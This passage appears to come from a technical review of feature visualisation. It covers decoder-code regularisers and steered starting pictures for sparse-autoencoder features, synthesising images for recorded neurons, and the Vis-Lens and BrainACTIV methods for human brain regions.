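Restricting the search to codes is not a strong prior here, since all 12 test cases ended in high-frequency noise from a random start. The decoder can evidently produce such noise, unlike the 2016 generator, which was trained against a discriminator.

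The method was tested on single channels of one layer and on sparse-autoencoder features of the same layer. Pixel-space regularisers transferred only in part:

| Technique | Single channels | Sparse-autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening high frequencies in the gradient | usually helped | helped or made no difference |
| Small random shifts, rotations and scalings | usually helped | mixed results |
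| Total variation | helped at a weight of 0.5, blurred above it | usually harmful, even at 0.5 |
| Blurring the gradient | helped if mild | usually harmful |
| Penalty on values beyond ±3 | usually helped | usually helped |
| Penalty on the mean and spread of the code | inconsistent | usually helped |

The last two are specific to codes. Normal codes resemble draws from a standard Gaussian, and the decoder produces garish colours for values far outside that range. The final penalty is

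|mean(z)| + |sd(z) − 1|,

where sd is the standard deviation. If the penalty is zero and the code has d numbers, its norm is exactly √d, the norm of a typical draw. A squared-norm penalty would instead pull the code towards zero, which is the most likely code but an untypical one. Gaussian static also has the right mean and spread, though, so this penalty cannot exclude noise.

### Starting from a steered picture

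The starting picture prevented the collapse into noise. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* produces this picture by steering, which means adding a large multiple of the feature's direction to the layer's activations while the model generates a picture. It then encodes the picture to get the starting code.

A starting point acts as a prior because the search is short and tends to move towards the nearest local maximum. Its influence fades as the number of steps increases. At the learning rate used in the experiments, 100 steps gave clean pictures, while 1000 or 2000 steps brought back high-frequency artefacts.

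Unusually, this prior depends on the feature, because each feature has its own steering direction. That makes it harder to tell what the search contributed. For one feature, strong steering alone produced flowers, and the finished picture also showed flowers, so the search may have added very little.

Comparing the two pictures can help, as it did for Augustin and colleagues. For another feature, the search produced diagonal strokes from several random seeds and at every noise level tested, while the steered pictures had no consistent diagonal. The diagonal must therefore have come from the search. Real images that activated the feature also shared a diagonal composition, which was easy to miss because their subjects were so different. A third feature gave human figures at two noise levels, but at the remaining level it gave a plain picture that resembled the starting one. The activation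 there was only 1.8, compared with up to 6.7 elsewhere, which suggests that the search had barely moved from its starting point.

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* concludes that sparse-autoencoder features give much clearer pictures than single channels. The published examples support this, but they are selected, and the two groups had different regularisers, each tuned by eye. The evaluation covers one layer and relies on visual inspection, without ratings by independent viewers. Calibration used only the first 30 channels and the first 30 features.

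The activations do not settle the matter either. One channel that gave a jumble of fur and eyes reached 14.3, compared with its normal 3 to 5, and the paper calls such results adversarial. The diagonal feature reached 10.6, compared with its normal 3 to 4, but the paper counts this in the feature's favour. Both activations are about three times the normal level, which is a reason for caution in both cases.

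### Pictures for brain cells

In 2019, three groups published experiments in which they synthesised pictures for recorded neurons and showed them to the animals. Carlos Ponce and colleagues searched over the codes of an image generator, using the firing of cells in monkeys' visual cortex to decide which codes to keep. The other two groups first fitted a deep network to recorded responses, then searched for pictures that the network predicted would have the desired effect. Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo did this with monkeys, and Edgar Walker and colleagues did it with mice.

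A weak prior is a bigger problem when a fitted network stands in for the cell, because the search tends to find pictures for which the network overestimates the cell's response. Such a picture may reveal a real fault when we are studying a classifier, but here the fault is in the fitted network, so we learn nothing about the cell from it.

Showing the picture to the animal exposes this error, because the cell will fire less than the network predicted. But it doesn't expose a prior that is too strong, because if a cell responds to a curved edge and the generator adds a face around it, the cell will still fire. To find out whether the face matters, the experimenters would also have to show the edge alone.

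Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, take a different approach with a system called Vis-Lens. They study whole regions of the human brain, using published brain scans of people looking at photographs. Vis-Lens summarises each photograph with CLIP, and a further network learns to turn the summary into a code z and back. Training pulls each code towards a Gaussian that depends on the region's response r, measured in standard deviations from its average:

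mean = μ_pos if r > 0, otherwise μ_neg; standard deviation = |λ/(r + ε)|,

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With λ = 1, a response of 2 gives a standard deviation of 0.5, while a response of 0.1 gives one of about 10. Photographs that strongly raise the region's activity therefore gather tightly around one centre, and those that strongly lower it gather around the other. Photographs with little effect can lie almost anywhere.

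Making a picture then requires no search. Vis-Lens moves the code of an existing photograph part of the way towards a centre,

z′ = αμ + (1 − α)z,

and Stable Diffusion draws the result. Zhao and colleagues call the two-centred Gaussian a prior, but it contains the response under study and so does the work of the activation term. The part that favours some pictures whatever the region responds to comes from CLIP and Stable Diffusion, and it is a strong prior.

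The two centres rest on the assumption that all the pictures that strongly excite a brain region belong together. Zhao and colleagues designed the method partly for regions with mixed selectivity, which respond to images with little in common. If such a region responds to both faces and buildings, the method pulls photographs of both towards the same centre. The picture generated there could blend the two or show only one, much as a single prototype may mix red and green peppers.

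Zhao and colleagues compared Vis-Lens with BrainACTIV, which moves the CLIP summary along a single direction to raise a region's activity and in the opposite direction to lower it. When the aim was to lower predicted activity, Vis-Lens did so in all seven regions of their main comparison, while BrainACTIV raised it in four. Assuming a separate centre for low responses therefore seems better than assuming that they lie in the opposite direction from high ones.

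Of the seven regions, BrainACTIV raised predicted activity more in three, Vis-Lens did in three, and they tied in one. BrainACTIV did better in regions with a clear preference, such as the fusiform face area, where it raised predicted activity by 0.98 standard deviations and Vis-Lens by 0.89. Its pictures were less realistic there, with an FID of 256 compared with 154 for Vis-Lens.

These are all predictions, since nobody has yet shown the pictures to people in a scanner. Zhao and colleagues predicted the responses with a network based on the image model DINO rather than CLIP, so the results are less likely to come merely from errors in the system that made the pictures. They also repeated the predictions with a network fitted to another person's scans. Most of the predicted changes were similar, but the decrease in a region that responds to written words shrank from 0.28 to 0.09 standard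 deviations.
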